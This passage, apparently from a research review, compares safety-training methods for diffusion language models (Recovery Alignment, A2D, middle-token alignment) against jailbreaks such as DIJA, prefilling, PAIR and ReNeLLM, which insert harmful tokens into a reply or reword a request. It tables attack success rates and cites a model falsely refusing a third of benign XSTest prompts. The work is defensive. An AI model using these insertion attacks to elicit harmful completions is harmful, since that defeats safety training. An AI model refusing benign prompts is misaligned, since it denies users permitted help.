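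The paper traces the problem to training that always starts from a blank reply. This makes a harmful answer less likely when every position is blank, but not necessarily when some harmful tokens are already in place. The paper's remedy, Recovery Alignment, blanks some positions in harmful answers, has the model fill them in, and uses reinforcement learning to reward safe results. Because the sampler never changes a filled position, the model has to learn to write a safe reply around the remaining harmful tokens. The method made LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and MMaDA more resistant to inserted tokens and conventional attacks, with no clear loss across eleven tests of general ability.

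A2D also trains on harmful answers with random blanks, but teaches the model to stop rather than to write a refusal. At every blank in a harmful answer, the correct prediction is an end-of-text token. For harmless answers and refusals, the model learns to restore the original words. The share of words blanked out varies from almost none to all, so the training covers early and late stages of denoising. The researchers applied A2D to models that already had safety training, using 30,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of requests and answers with safety labels.

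The table compares A2D on LLaDA with two other kinds of further training. DIJA and prefilling put text into the reply, while PAIR and ReNeLLM reword the request.

| Further training | Plain requests | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Prefilling | DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 5.0% | 66.3% | 41.9% | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| Preferences between replies | 2.5% | 31.9% | 18.8% | 8.8% | 46.3% |
| A2D | 2.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

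A2D cut DIJA's success rate on LLaDA from over 80% to 1.3%, and on Dream to 0%. It did best against the attacks that most resemble its training, in which harmful text surrounds or precedes the blanks. When a single sentence was blank in an otherwise harmful answer, the attack success rate was close to zero. Against ReNeLLM, A2D was barely better than preference training.

A2D did little harm to LLaDA's ordinary abilities. The model scored 66.1 on general knowledge tests after either refusal training or A2D, and did slightly better with A2D on mathematics and coding. *A2D* also reports no false refusals on XSTest, which is surprising because Lee and colleagues found that Dream refused 33% of those prompts without any defense. *A2D*'s count may cover a different model, or include only replies that the end-of-text tokens cut short. An empty reply is less useful than a refusal because it does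 not tell the user what went wrong. However, the model can reject a harmful request up to 19.3 times faster if it stops when the first blank has a high enough probability of being an end-of-text token.

Xie and colleagues' method, middle-token alignment, trains a model to refuse partway through its reply. Training starts from a blank reply, so the model gets no practice at recovery. The method resisted attacks well in the team's own tests, but *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* found that it left models vulnerable to compliant tokens already in the reply, as one would expect if they never see such tokens in training.

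Any-Depth Alignment inserts turn-opening markers partway through a reply and does not retrain the model. It therefore needs no training examples of partial answers, but it depends on the original safety training having produced a usable signal at those markers.

### Whose mistakes the model practices on

In structured prediction, DAgger and dynamic oracles made it possible to train a system on the states its own mistakes led to. Most recovery training for language models instead uses harmful text that researchers supply.

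| Method | Partial text in training | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues' recovery examples | The start of a supplied harmful answer | A refusal |
| Backtracking with a reset | The start of a supplied harmful answer | A reset token and a safe reply |
| Backtracking with reinforcement learning | Inserted harmful passages, then the model's own replies | A deletion command and a safe continuation |
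| Recovery Alignment | A supplied harmful answer with blanks | A safe reply around the remaining words |
| A2D | A supplied harmful answer with blanks | End-of-text tokens |
| Middle-token alignment | Blanks only | A refusal in the middle |

Supplying the mistakes is more practical than waiting for the model to make them. At the rate Wang and colleagues measured for the aligned LLaDA, researchers would need about 78 plain harmful requests to collect one harmful answer. Attacks would produce more harmful answers, but the training examples would then reflect the attacks the researchers happened to choose. Recovery Alignment is a compromise, since the model writes its own continuation from a supplied starting point.

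PUMA followed the model's own order during training but always filled in the chosen digits correctly, so the model never practiced continuing from its own mistakes. It did worse on long carries than training on random blanks. A2D's random blanks may therefore be a sensible choice, because they prepare the model for many orders, but its training doesn't include the particular harmful text that LLaDA or Dream would write.

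That gap could matter most for harm that develops gradually. A model might start answering a harmless question and drift into dangerous detail, or refuse at first and comply later in the reply. A model trained on supplied answers that are harmful from the first sentence gets little practice at noticing such a change. The best evidence comes from Sel and colleagues' backtracking models, where adding practice on the models' own replies cut harmful answers to plain requests from 14–17% to 1–2%. A similar comparison for diffusion models would need to vary only the source of the harmful text, keeping the rewards and the amount of training the same.

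Recovery training also requires a way to recognize the mistake. Zhang and colleagues note that unsafe text is often easy to identify after the model has written it, while false statements and reasoning errors can be harder to spot. Biased portrayal is harder still to detect, because a single story about a male manager contains no mistake. The bias appears only across many stories, so a method that examines one reply at a time finds nothing to revise.
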